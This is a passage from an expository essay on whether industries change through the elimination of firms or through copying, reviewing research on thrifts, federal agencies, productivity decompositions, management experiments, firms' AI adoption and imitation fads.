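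Conversions outweigh openings when measured by assets instead of by number of thrifts. The thrifts that converted held roughly twice the assets of those that opened. This comparison exaggerates the importance of conversion, because new thrifts are counted when they are smallest, while converting thrifts have had years to grow. The yearly figures also vary enormously, so a few very large conversions could account for much of the total. Still, we can't assume that most savers who came under a new plan did so because their old thrift had closed.

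Another limit is that the state published no reports for six of the years between 1897 and 1904, so Haveman and Rao had to assign random dates to conversions that fell in the gaps. More importantly, foundings and conversions alone cannot show whether thrifts with the old plans failed faster than the rest. New thrifts with new plans would have made the old plans rarer even if every thrift had faced the same risk of closing, and that change would have come from entry, not elimination.

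The thrifts' conversions also suggest that inertia can slow change and make it piecemeal without preventing it. Of the 64 conversions that began from a basic plan, 34 were to a hybrid containing that plan. Haveman and Rao compare a complete switch to a religious conversion, since members had to give up strongly held ideas about mutual help and disciplined saving. A hybrid let them keep some of these ideas.

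### Where new organizations get their practices

If populations change through births, a theory of that change has to explain why new organizations differ from those that died. The replicator equation for elimination avoids this question through the assumption that each new unit takes over the practice of an existing one, drawn at random. Organizational ecology mostly left the question open. Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, argues that the field's central weakness is its lack of an account of how knowledge of what works passes from one organization to another.

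The philosophers of science Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz had gone further in 2009 and denied that the theory was Darwinian at all. Organizational ecologists define a population as a set of organizations with the same form. If one member develops a completely new form, it no longer belongs to the set, so by definition the population has not evolved. Biologists avoid this problem because they define a species by descent and interaction, so offspring remain members however unusual they are.

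Dollimore accepts this criticism but thinks the theory is incomplete rather than mistaken. To complete it, she uses the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which are copied, and interactors, which interact with their environment and succeed or fail in it. In biology these are roughly genes and organisms. In business they would be knowledge and firms, and either can disappear while the other survives. Hannan and Freeman had treated adaptation and selection as competing explanations. Hull's distinction lets researchers discuss them together, but it doesn't show how much of either occurs.

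Haveman and Rao review some evidence on how founders learn. Founders may copy an organization they know directly, or get a composite picture from lawyers and accountants who advise many founders. They often copy one feature and avoid another. New hotels in Manhattan, for example, tended to match their nearest competitors in price but differ from them in size. Observers at the time said some of the hybrid thrift plans were mistakes by people trying to reproduce an existing plan, which fits Alchian's earlier point that bad copying could lead to something new.

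Founders' choices can change a population as fast as selective failure can. Thrifts opened at a rate of about seven a year in a population of around 155, a turnover of a little under 5% a year if closures roughly kept pace. If founders had copied existing thrifts at random and only thrifts with the old plans had closed, a new plan would have taken a little under 50 years to go from 10% of thrifts to 90%. It would have taken just as long if all founders had chosen the new plan and thrifts with the old plans had failed no faster than the rest. The observers who attributed some hybrid plans to mistakes also reported that others were deliberate adjustments to local needs, so founders did not choose plans entirely by chance. Much of what ecologists classify as replacement may therefore depend on founders deciding which existing organizations to imitate. This process differs from emulation as defined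 here only in that the imitators had not yet opened for business.

### Removing firms before they have finished learning

Daniel Levinthal argued in *Organizational Adaptation and Environmental Selection* (1991) that adaptation and selection depend on each other. Organizations become inert partly because they have adapted successfully, since a firm that has learned to do something well has good reason to keep doing it. Selection, in turn, requires some inertia. If every firm remade itself completely each year, last year's losses would not help predict next year's results, and bankruptcy would remove firms more or less at random.

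Levinthal and Posen built a simulation to test how well elimination works on firms that are still learning. Each firm makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a portable music player should use flash memory or a disk drive. Ten belong to one problem, say research, and ten to another, say marketing. The value of each decision depends on seven others, five in the same problem and two in the other. Many of the roughly one million possible combinations are traps like the one facing Alchian's grasshopper on the mound of rocks: any single change makes things worse, although a much better combination exists elsewhere.

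In each run, 200 firms start from random combinations and try to improve them over 100 periods by altering one decision at a time. They follow one of four methods:

- Blind firms have to put a change into practice to find out whether it helps, and reverse it next period if it doesn't.
- Integrated firms can test a change beforehand, for example with a prototype, and adopt it only if it improves the whole firm.
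- Parallel firms also test beforehand, but have separate departments that work on the two problems at once and judge a change only by its effect on their own.
- Sequential firms have the same departments but work only on the first problem until period 30.

When no firm was removed, all four methods led to the same average performance, 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levinthal and Posen then let firms fail. A firm's chance of surviving each period was the ratio of its current performance to the best firm's, raised to a power that set how harsh competition was. Because this was a simulation, they could also work out how well the removed firms would eventually have done.

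Under harsh competition, which removed about 95% of firms, most survivors would not have made a top group of the same size if all firms had been left alone. This was true of 71% of surviving blind firms, 65% of integrated ones, 66% of parallel ones and 77% of sequential ones. About 95% of survivors picked by lottery would have been wrong, so elimination still did better than chance. Its advantage was much smaller under mild competition, where 41 of the 102 surviving blind firms did not belong in the top 102, compared with about 50 under a lottery.

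The errors arose because early performance predicted final performance poorly. At period 15, the correlation between the two was 0.52 for integrated firms, 0.36 for blind firms and only 0.27 for sequential firms. Sequential firms improved fast at first, and removing the weakest seemed to work very well. But when the survivors turned to the second problem in period 30, much of what they had learned about the first became obsolete, and many of the removed firms would have overtaken them.

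When survival depended on the past twenty periods instead of only the latest one, mistakes became more common for every method except blind search, because the older results predated the firms' improvements. Removing firms all at once in period 15, as a venture capitalist might, also produced more mistakes than removing them gradually.

In a contest between the methods, integrated firms started as half of the population and ended as 63% of the survivors, although left alone they would have done no better than blind firms. Reliability helped them survive even though the model didn't reward it directly. Hannan and Freeman had assumed that customers and officials prefer reliable organizations, but Levinthal and Posen got a similar result from performance alone.

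The high error rates make the harm look greater than it was. Under harsh competition, the average survivor among integrated firms ended only 0.0047 ahead of the average survivor among blind ones, less than 1% of typical performance. Many of the wrongly removed firms would have been only slightly better than those that stayed. The model also assumes stable conditions, no new firms and no copying. Each firm changes only through its own discoveries, which are lost when it closes. If survivors could copy one another or hire staff from failed firms, early mistakes would do less harm. Levinthal and Posen similarly conclude that gentler competition may leave society better off where a firm's knowledge does disappear with it.

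### Agencies that cannot go bankrupt

Government agencies have no profits to lose, so studying them tests whether the ecologists' argument applies outside markets. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues followed 142 independent US federal agencies from 1935 to 2011 in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* They counted an agency as dead if the government abolished it, split it up or merged it with another. By the end, 74 had died, more than half of them within twelve years of their creation. That is a death rate of about 1.5% a year, three times the rate Fazal's figures imply for states between 1816 and 1945.

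To measure core change, Kuipers and colleagues counted the purposes that each agency added to or removed from its official mission. Such changes should shorten an agency's life if the inertia argument is right and prolong it if the adaptation view is right. Neither effect was statistically significant, but changes were too rare to rule out an effect. The best estimate is that each added purpose cut the risk of termination by about two-thirds, but the data are also compatible with an increase of about 80%.

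An agency's risk of termination did depend on how many agencies existed. The risk fell as the number rose toward 64, then increased beyond that point. Ecologists expect this pattern because the first organizations of a kind make it familiar and respectable, which helps all of them, while later ones compete for the same resources, in this case budgets and political support. The effect was concentrated among agencies between three and eight years old. Young agencies were especially vulnerable once the president who had created them left office.

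Kuipers and colleagues take this as evidence of selection. But the number of agencies in any given year is the same for all of them, so its apparent effect could be due to anything else that changed over time, including the end of the New Deal and of wartime administration. Almost half of the agencies that died had been both created and abolished under Roosevelt and Truman. The number of agencies also doesn't explain which ones die. Agencies with small budgets had more than three times the risk of the others, and a built-in expiry date also raised the risk, but neither is a sign of poor performance.

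Estimates of how often agencies die also depend on what counts as death. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. David Lewis later found that 60% of a sample of 426 agencies disappeared between 1946 and 1997. One reason for the gap is that Lewis treated an agency with a new name and new functions as a new agency. When the National Archives became the National Archives and Records Service in 1949, it kept the same head, building and staff. By Lewis's criteria, one agency ended and another began, while Kuipers and colleagues recorded a single agency that had changed its name.

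## How much productivity growth comes from firms closing, and how much from survivors improving?

By the most widely used method, about a quarter of productivity growth in American manufacturing comes from plants opening and closing, and the rest from plants that survive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, followed individual plants between the 1977 and 1987 censuses of manufactures. They measured multifactor productivity, which is output relative to a weighted combination of labour, equipment, buildings and materials. It rose by 10.2% over the decade.

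They split the increase using the same identity as in the ten-firm example, then tried other measures and weights. "Net entry" is the sum of the entry and exit terms.

| Measure and weights | Within plants | Reallocation | Cross term | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity, starting output shares | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Multifactor productivity, average output shares | 65% | 10% | none | 25% |
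| Output per hour, starting output shares | 45% | −13% | 37% | 31% |
| Output per hour, starting shares of hours worked | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |

The contribution of net entry hardly changes from row to row, but that of improvement within plants ranges from 45% to 77%. The last two rows describe the same factories over the same decade, but differ because some plants became more productive by cutting staff. Such a plant loses share if shares are measured in hours, which makes the cross term negative, but it may keep or gain share of output. For example, the average American steelworker worked at a plant with 7,000 employees in 1980 and one with 4,000 in 1985, while output per hour rose sharply. Errors in the data have a similar effect, since a plant that overstates its hours looks larger and less productive than it is.

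The contribution of new plants to productivity growth also depends on the time span measured. Over one year, new plants account for about 1% of manufacturing employment, so they cannot contribute much. Over ten years they account for about 26%, and by then many of the weakest have closed and the others have had time to learn.

Net entry also accounted for a larger share of growth in bad times, mainly because surviving plants contributed less. Its share was 25% in 1977–82, 14% in the boom years of 1982–87 and 35% in 1987–92. Net entry added about 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points in those periods, while surviving plants added about 2, 6 and 2.

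In US retailing, by contrast, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all growth in labour productivity in the 1990s came from productive new shops displacing much less productive ones. Much of that growth reflected the productivity gap between new branches of national chains and the independent shops that closed. A factory can often install new machines in its old building, but a corner shop can't turn itself into a large store with a national supply system.

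These figures count shops, though, not companies. A chain's new branch counts as an entry, even though the company already existed and is repeating its own practice at a new site, much as the oil companies did with petrol stations. If we count companies instead, much of the same change consists of independent retailers closing while surviving chains grow. This is strong evidence of elimination, but not of new companies bringing in new practices.

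### What should newcomers be compared with?

Foster and colleagues compared the new plants of 1987 with the average plant of 1977, so a new plant that only kept up with a decade of general progress would seem to have raised productivity. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, object that this method credits entry with progress that survivors also made. They instead compare new firms with survivors at the end of the period, and closing firms with survivors at the start.

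Suppose ten equal firms each have a productivity of 100. Two close and two others open, and five years later all ten firms are at 110. The average would have risen by 10 points even if no firm had opened or closed. The table shows how three methods divide those 10 points. It also shows how they divide the growth in value added per worker in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, when the country was moving to a market economy. That growth totaled 50.3 log points, a logarithmic version of percentage points.

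| Benchmark for entry and exit | Example: survivors | Example: entry | Example: exit | Slovenia: survivors | Slovenia: entry | Slovenia: exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at the start | 8 | 2 | 0 | 34.5 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Midpoint of the start and end averages | 8 | 1 | 1 | 34.7 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| Survivors at the same date | 10 | 0 | 0 | 44.9 | −2.3 | 7.7 |

In 2000 Slovenia's new firms were about 11% less productive than the survivors, so they lowered the average. Under the method of Foster and colleagues, however, their contribution to productivity growth is almost 10 points. The two methods nearly agree over a single year, at −2.2 and −2.9 points, but they diverge over longer periods as general progress accumulates. Closures raised average productivity by either method, because the firms that closed had been about 31% less productive than the survivors.

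With the third benchmark, entry and exit together account for about 11% of Slovenia's growth instead of about 32%. Melitz and Polanec also found more reallocation than the older methods show. Movement of workers toward the more productive survivors added about 12 points, roughly a quarter of the total. Improvement in the average surviving firm accounted for about two-thirds of the growth.

The same adjustment would cut net entry's contribution to American productivity growth from 26% to about 6%, though rounding in the published averages means the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. If surviving plants' multifactor productivity in 1977 is set at 100, it reached 110 by 1987. New plants were at 109 in 1987, when they made 21% of output. The plants that closed had been at 96 in 1977, when they made 22% of output. Measured against survivors, entry therefore subtracts about 0.2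 points from growth and exit adds about 0.9.

Neither method shows what would have happened if no plants could have opened or closed. Survivors may have improved because newcomers were taking their customers, but the third benchmark counts all of that improvement as the survivors' contribution. It is better for comparing newcomers with survivors, but it probably understates how much turnover matters to growth.

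### China's new firms

Turnover plays a much larger role in the Chinese evidence. Brandt, Van Biesebroeck and colleagues (2023), in *Where Has All the Dynamism Gone?*, cite earlier work by three of them that attributed 72% of productivity growth in Chinese manufacturing between 1998 and 2007 to net entry, the combined effect of firms entering and exiting. Net entry contributed 2.9 percentage points a year in China, compared with 0.3 in the United States in 1977–87. Survivors contributed about 1.1 points a year in China, not much more than the 0.8 points in the United States.

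The choice of benchmark also matters here because productivity was growing so fast. A stricter formula, which removes part of the productivity gap between new and closing firms, reduces the contribution of net entry to 1.2 points a year. Net entry still accounts for more than half of China's growth under that formula, compared with 14% in the United States.

Some of the apparent turnover is not real. The survey covers only firms with annual sales of at least 5 million yuan, so a workshop that reaches that threshold can look like a new firm. A state company that reorganizes and receives a new identification number can look like a closure and an opening.

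Still, the contrast with the United States is too large to dismiss, and the lack of reallocation helps explain it. Labour and capital barely moved toward more productive existing firms, and this reallocation raised productivity by at most about 4% over nine years. Inefficient firms with ties to the state continued to receive support. With so little reallocation, growth depended more on which firms opened and closed.

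The growth attributed to new firms may also include a good deal of copying by their founders. Growth was unusually even across Chinese manufacturing, with 18 of 29 industries contributing roughly in proportion to their size. The study of 1998–2007 links this pattern to investment, imitation and knowledge from abroad. The boom in firm turnover may not have lasted, since Brandt and colleagues describe 2007–08 as an apparent turning point.

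### How well does closure pick out the worst firms?

In the American data, the plants that closed had been only 4% less productive than the survivors. Differences within an industry are far larger. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that, in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. If productivity in both groups of plants followed a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen plant that closed would have been more productive than a randomly chosen survivor about 45% of the time, compared with 50% if plants closed at random.

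That calculation is rough, and other data show larger gaps. In China, firms in their final year were about 14% less productive than other firms, but most of that gap opened shortly before they closed. A firm that is losing customers produces less with the same staff and machines, so low productivity can be a result of failure as well as a cause.

Most of these studies also measure output by its value, because few surveys record physical quantities. Suppose two bakeries use the same staff, ovens and flour. The first bakes 120 loaves a day and sells them for £1 each. The second bakes 100 and sells them for £1.30, perhaps because it has no competitor nearby. The second looks more productive because it takes in £130 a day and the first only £120. If each needs £125 a day to stay open, the first closes, even though it bakes more bread with the same inputs.

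In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries, such as concrete and bread, where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Plants that produced more physical output from the same inputs tended to charge lower prices. Efficiency and strong demand each helped a plant survive, so markets select on profitability, which depends on both. This supports Alchian's original claim, which was about profits, but not the stronger claim that competition removes inefficient methods.

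Young plants charged less than established ones, so measuring productivity by sales makes them look less efficient than they are. Correcting for price would therefore raise the estimated contribution of entry, whereas Melitz and Polanec's benchmark lowers it.

In contrast, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the `fitter'?*, found that relative profitability had no significant effect on the survival of new American companies, although more productive ones were more likely to survive. Investors may support a young company through years of losses, which would weaken the link between current profit and survival. Productivity and profitability together explained only a modest part of the differences in exit.

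Market share also shifts only weakly toward more productive firms. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) found that manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States grew only slightly faster if they were more productive than their rivals. Improvements in productivity mattered more for growth than its existing level, and the link between productivity and growth was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) found that efficient firms in Italy and France earned persistently higher profits but grew little faster, if at all.

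### Evidence from jobs instead of productivity

*How Destructive Is Innovation?* (Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, 2019) avoids the problem of measuring each firm's productivity by using employment records for nearly all private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. In its model, growth can come from firms improving their own products, taking over a rival's product with a better version, or creating new products.

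These sources of growth affect employment differently. When one company takes over another's product, the winner gains many jobs and the loser loses many, and may close. When a company improves a product it already sells, employment usually changes less. Garcia-Macia and his colleagues chose the rates of each kind of innovation that best reproduced the job gains and losses in the data. Very large gains and losses were too rare for takeovers of rivals' products to be the main source of growth. Firms less than five years old also employed too few people to account for most growth. They concluded that most growth came from existing firms, and that improving their own products contributed more than taking over those of others.

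The method assumes that employment depends on the number and quality of a firm's products, and that it changes because of innovation. If a company takes over a market slowly, hiring a few people each year, the model may count the takeover as a series of small improvements to the company's own products. A firm may also hire for reasons unrelated to innovation, such as its products coming into fashion. Still, the result agrees with the plant data on the main point, that survivors contribute more than newcomers in the United States.

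It also shows that a large company can lose one product to a rival and survive, so competition can eliminate a practice from the market without closing any firm. Taking over a product usually involves some copying. In models of this kind, the winner starts from the quality the loser had reached and improves on it.

### How much of the improvement is copying?

No productivity decomposition can show how much of surviving firms' improvement comes from copying and how much from invention. A large survey that asked firms where each improvement came from would help, but none covers a whole economy in enough detail to measure the split. The best evidence comes from studies of particular products and practices.

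Copying takes money and time. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products. On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much money as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Even so, competitors copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. A firm that spends this much on copying must do a good deal of development itself, so much of the within-unit term probably mixes copying with the firm's own improvements.

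In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues tested what copying could achieve through an experiment with 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. At 14 randomly chosen plants, international consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping managers adopt practices that were standard in well-run factories elsewhere, such as recording why machines stopped and tracking yarn stocks. Six control plants received only the diagnosis. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants than the owners of the control plants.

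The firms could have adopted these practices earlier, but some owners had not heard of them and others did not believe they would be profitable. Competition had not eliminated the badly managed firms either. Bloom and his colleagues argue that well-managed firms could not easily expand and drive out the rest, because their owners had limited time and were reluctant to delegate control.

When Bloom and three colleagues returned about nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left. They were still clearly better managed than the control plants. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) also reports that many of the practices had spread to other plants within the same firms, but few had spread to other firms in the study. A 17% gain at a neighbouring company did not lead to widespread copying, perhaps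 because outsiders could not see what had caused it. The sample is small and comes from one industry in one region, but it provides rare experimental evidence that firms can fail to copy a profitable practice for years.

Copying may also have slowed in rich countries. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal (2016), in *The Best versus the Rest*, compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry across 24 countries with the rest. Between 2001 and 2013, labour productivity in manufacturing grew by 2.8% a year among the leaders and 0.6% a year among the rest. At those rates, the leaders' advantage grows by about 30% in twelve years. The gap widened even more in services.

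A widening gap does not prove that laggards copy less. The leaders may have invented faster, or they may have raised their prices, which makes them look more productive in these data. The firms in the top 5% also change from year to year, so the comparison doesn't follow a fixed group.

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates (2023) tried to separate such explanations in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* In their model, a leader and a follower compete in each market, and at some rate the follower learns enough to catch up. They asked which change would best reproduce several American trends at once, including higher profits, greater concentration and fewer new firms. A fall in the rate at which followers learn from leaders reproduced these trends much better than changes in taxes, research subsidies or the cost of entry. But Akcigit and Ates can't observe this rate directly and infer it from the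 trends it is supposed to explain, so a cause they left out of the model could account for some of its apparent effect.

### Firms that adopt AI

Early studies of AI adoption show both reallocation and improvement within firms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina and her colleagues used employees' résumés to measure how much American companies invested in AI skills during the 2010s. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales and employment, mainly by developing new products. The growth was concentrated among companies that were already large. Their productivity did not clearly rise, so the main effect was to shift business toward companies that adopted AI.

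European evidence shows more change inside firms. Iñaki Aldasoro and his colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4% on average, with no sign of job cuts in the short run. The gains were larger in medium-sized and large firms. If that pattern persists, AI could raise average productivity both by improving large adopters and by helping them take business from smaller rivals. Neither study gives the full split between these routes, which would also require data on the productivity of firms that opened and closed.

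Research on American factories shows why it is important to count closures. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) uses census surveys for 2017 and 2021, before most firms had access to generative AI. Plants became less productive at first after adopting AI, especially older plants, some of which had abandoned useful management routines. Plants that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster than others, but that comparison includes only plants that survived. If AI disrupted some early adopters so badly that they closed, leaving them out would make the technology look more beneficial to the average adopter than it was.

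## Is elimination always blind, and is copying always deliberate?

People often eliminate competitors on purpose and often copy a practice without knowing what it does. Alchian's descriptions fit the natural assumption that elimination is blind and copying is deliberate. He wrote that the environment had "adopted" survivors like his lucky travellers, and he treated imitation as a form of conscious adaptation.

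| | Blind | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The energy company Enron goes bankrupt in December 2001 as investors and trading partners lose confidence in it | Prosecutors win the conviction of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which ends its right to audit public companies |
| Copying | A shopkeeper charges the usual markup in the trade without knowing where it came from | After losing to Prussia, France studies the German army and adopts its staff organization |

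Enron's share price collapsed after it reported a loss of $1 billion. The people who sold its shares or stopped trading with it were protecting themselves, and few were trying to rid the market of Enron's way of doing business. Andersen's elimination, however, was deliberate, as Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021) recount in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with 85,000 employees, some of whom had destroyed documents about Enron. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm, so even a deliberate elimination can be a mistake.

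Firms eliminate one another deliberately through takeovers. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated in 2021 that 5% to 7% of the drug-industry acquisitions they studied were meant to stop a project that threatened the buyer's own products. Austria, Prussia and Russia eliminated Poland by agreement. Governments can also let a firm die by refusing to help, as American officials did with the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, six months after helping a buyer rescue Lehman's rival Bear Stearns. The officials later said they had no legal power to save Lehman, which some economists dispute. If the officials were right, they did not choose Lehman's failure.

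### Copying when nobody knows what works

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organizations in the same field become alike mainly because of the state and the professions, and no longer because of market competition. Their paper *The Iron Cage Revisited* describes three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from those an organization depends on, such as a government that requires every hospital to keep the same accounts. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train at similar schools and take the same ideas from one employer to the next. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't understand their technology, or can't agree on their goals, model their organization on one that seems successful.

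None of these pressures requires the shared practice to be efficient. Managers may each try rationally to improve their own organizations, yet make them more alike without making them better. Only mimetic pressure always involves copying. An accounting law, for example, can make hospitals alike even if none of them looks at what the others do.

If DiMaggio and Powell are right about uncertainty, managers should rely more on what others do when results are hard to judge. Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner tested this by studying which investment banks buyers chose to advise them on 539 acquisitions made between 1988 and 1993. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (1996) distinguishes between copying what is common, copying organizations with certain features (such as large size), and copying what appears to have worked. A bank had a good record if its earlier clients had paid low premiums,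 that is, little more than the market price for the companies they bought.

*Corporations Learn from Each Other* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) reports that buyers favoured banks with good records only when the results were extremely clear. Some banks whose clients had paid high premiums still found new clients, which Haunschild attributed to the banks' fame. When the target company was hard to value or the bankers' skill was hard to judge, buyers relied less on premiums and more on how many other firms used a bank. The same managers may therefore follow results in one deal and popularity in the next. Choosing a popular bank wasn't necessarily thoughtless, since it may have had strengths that premiums don't measure.

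Barnett and colleagues doubt that many studies of this kind have found copying. They criticize Haveman's *Follow the Leader* (1993), for example, for treating savings and loan associations as imitators when they entered markets that similar associations had entered. Something else may have attracted them all. Another study found that clients were more likely to leave Andersen when others had left, and concluded that they were imitating each other. But Andersen was collapsing, which gave every client the same reason to leave.

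To avoid this problem, Barnett and colleagues studied which of the four remaining large auditors 527 of Andersen's clients chose next. Imitation would lead a company to choose its rivals' auditors, but competition would give it a reason to avoid them, because an auditor sees its clients' plans and might leak them. A company's odds of choosing an auditor were about 17% lower if that auditor already worked for one of the company's slightly smaller rivals. Companies were also more likely to leave their auditor the year after it took on a larger rival.

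Both of these results pass only a lenient statistical test. For all rivals together, the estimated effect was close to zero, but the data are compatible with the odds falling or rising by up to about a fifth, so some imitation is possible. Companies also preferred auditors that already handled much of their industry. Ten extra percentage points of market share raised an auditor's odds by roughly a tenth. Barnett and colleagues treat market share as a measure of expertise, but companies simply copying the most common choice would have produced the same pattern.

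### When the failures have disappeared

The comparison of factories that adopted AI left out plants that had closed. Managers looking for good practices have the same problem, because they can visit the firms that exist today but not the ones that failed. Jerker Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that leaving out failures can make a risky practice look good even if it has no effect on average performance.

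Suppose 100 firms follow a cautious practice, another 100 follow a bold one, and any firm that loses money closes. The cautious firms earn 4, 8, 12 or 16, in equal numbers. The bold practice doubles each result's distance from the average, so the bold firms earn −2, 6, 14 or 22, also in equal numbers.

| | Cautious practice | Bold practice |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Average result, all firms | 10 | 10 |
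| Firms that close | 0 | 25 |
| Average result, survivors | 10 | 14 |
| Firms among the 25 most profitable | 0 | 25 |

A manager who copies the boldness of successful firms takes on a one-in-four chance of closing and gains nothing on average. An observer with accurate figures for only the survivors will still conclude that boldness raises profits by 40%, and a magazine that profiles the 25 best firms will correctly report that all of them are bold.

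In this example, elimination and copying also have opposite effects. Closures reduce the bold practice's share of firms from 50% to 43%, while copying by impressed observers increases it. If enough cautious firms switch, the bold practice spreads even though it is the only one that causes firms to close.

The bold practice can look better even if it is worse. Suppose it also lowers each user's profit by 2, so that the results are −4, 4, 12 and 20, with an average of 8. The bold survivors still earn 12 on average, compared with 10 for the cautious firms. The 25 most profitable firms, which earn 20, are all bold, and the next 25, which earn 16, are all cautious. A firm would therefore do better to copy the second group than the first. Denrell and Chengwei Liu similarly showed in 2012 that the top performers can be less skilled on average than those just below them, because extreme success often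 depends on unusual risks or on early luck that builds on itself.

Information about failures helps only if people interpret it fairly. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the decisions were essentially the same. Alchian had made much the same point about people who depart from custom. Researchers can make a related mistake if they study only practices that have spread widely. Denrell and Balázs Kovács found in 2008 that doing so can produce spurious findings about why practices spread.

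Levinthal and Posen found errors in elimination when competition removes firms that are still learning. Luck can also cause errors. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), a firm's result is the sum of its skill and its luck, which carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally enormous. At first, elimination raises the average skill of the survivors. But after many rounds, only firms with extraordinary results remain, and most of them were lucky, so the survivors' average skill falls.

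### Waves of fashion

Copying successful firms can also make a whole industry adopt a practice and then drop it. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) simulates firms that respond to disappointing results by copying their most successful peers. Suppose a firm tries a new technique that has no effect and then happens to have an excellent year. Firms that had a bad year copy it. Some of them do well by chance, which attracts more firms. But the technique doesn't protect its users from bad luck, so many of them soon have a bad year and abandon it for whatever the most successful firm is doing by then.

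Waves of this kind appeared in the simulations even when the innovations were worthless, though they were most robust when the innovations helped a little. A fad is therefore not proof that a technique is useless. Nor is it proof that managers ignore evidence, since managers in the model respond to evidence but rely on a few conspicuous successes.

Real managers also pay attention to prestige. Strang and Still (2004) examined reports by managers on "benchmarking" teams, which look for practices in other companies that their own could use. The managers said they wanted to solve problems and improve performance, as the model assumes, but they also looked closely at prestigious firms, whether or not those firms performed best. A firm may keep its prestige through several poor years, so its practices could stay popular for longer than its results justify.

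Consultants can keep the cycle going without trying to manipulate anyone. *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, a later paper by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, describes a simulation in which consultants also copy their most successful peers. When a technique becomes popular, weak consultants start selling it, and their clients' poor results damage its reputation. The better consultants move to less crowded techniques, where their clients' success starts the next fashion.

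A fashionable technique may benefit the manager who adopts it, even if it does nothing for the firm. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, studied companies that had been linked in reports to quality programmes, employee empowerment and teamwork. These companies performed no better financially than others, but observers admired them more and rated them as more innovative and better managed. Their chief executives also earned more. The lack of any gain in profit therefore doesn't show that managers copied thoughtlessly, though the study doesn't prove that they adopted the techniques to raise their pay.

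### Why complex practices are hard to copy

Copiers can choose the right example to follow and still fail if the practice has many parts that depend on each other. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of complex strategies*, built a model in which a strategy consists of many decisions and the value of each depends on some of the others. He left out patents, scarce resources and threats of retaliation, so any difficulty in copying had to come from complexity alone.

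Suppose a successful strategy has 20 parts, and a copier has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The copier gets 19 right on average, which yields about 95% of the benefit if each part works independently. But if the strategy works only as a whole, the copier must get all 20 right, and the chance of that is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Most real strategies lie between these extremes. In Rivkin's model, small errors caused large losses when the parts were tightly connected. Firms had difficulty correcting these errors afterwards because improving one part at a time could leave them stuck with an inferior strategy, like Alchian's grasshopper on top of the wrong rock.

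Rivals can therefore fail to match a winning strategy for years even when everyone can see it, and a partial copy may be worse than none. Elimination avoids this problem because it removes or spares the whole firm, so the bakery's oven and flour survive or disappear together.

Copiers can be selective. *When mimicry leads to divergence* studied esports teams, whose strategies and coordination are visible to researchers. The teams considered both what a competitor did and whether it fitted their own way of playing. Teams with good communication or long experience together were better able to adopt practices that did not fit easily.

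### Reasons to copy anyway

A bad copy can help a firm even when it doesn't produce one of the accidental inventions that Alchian described. *How Much to Copy?* finds that copying also dislodges a firm from its current habits. If a firm is performing poorly and small changes no longer help, copying half of a rival's practices may make it perform worse at first, but may then let it find improvements that it could not have reached by small changes alone.

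Firms may even gain by copying others that know no more than they do. Park and Puranam's *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials* reports simulations in which copying corrected some of the weaknesses of learning from one's own experience. For example, a firm that gives up a good method after one unlucky try will never find out on its own that the method was good. If it sees another firm using the method, it may try again.

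Whom firms copy partly determines how much variety remains in an industry. *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021) shows that when firms start out closely matched, the leader keeps changing, so firms that copy the leader encounter many practices. If one firm stays ahead for long, everybody copies the same practices, and better combinations may go undiscovered.

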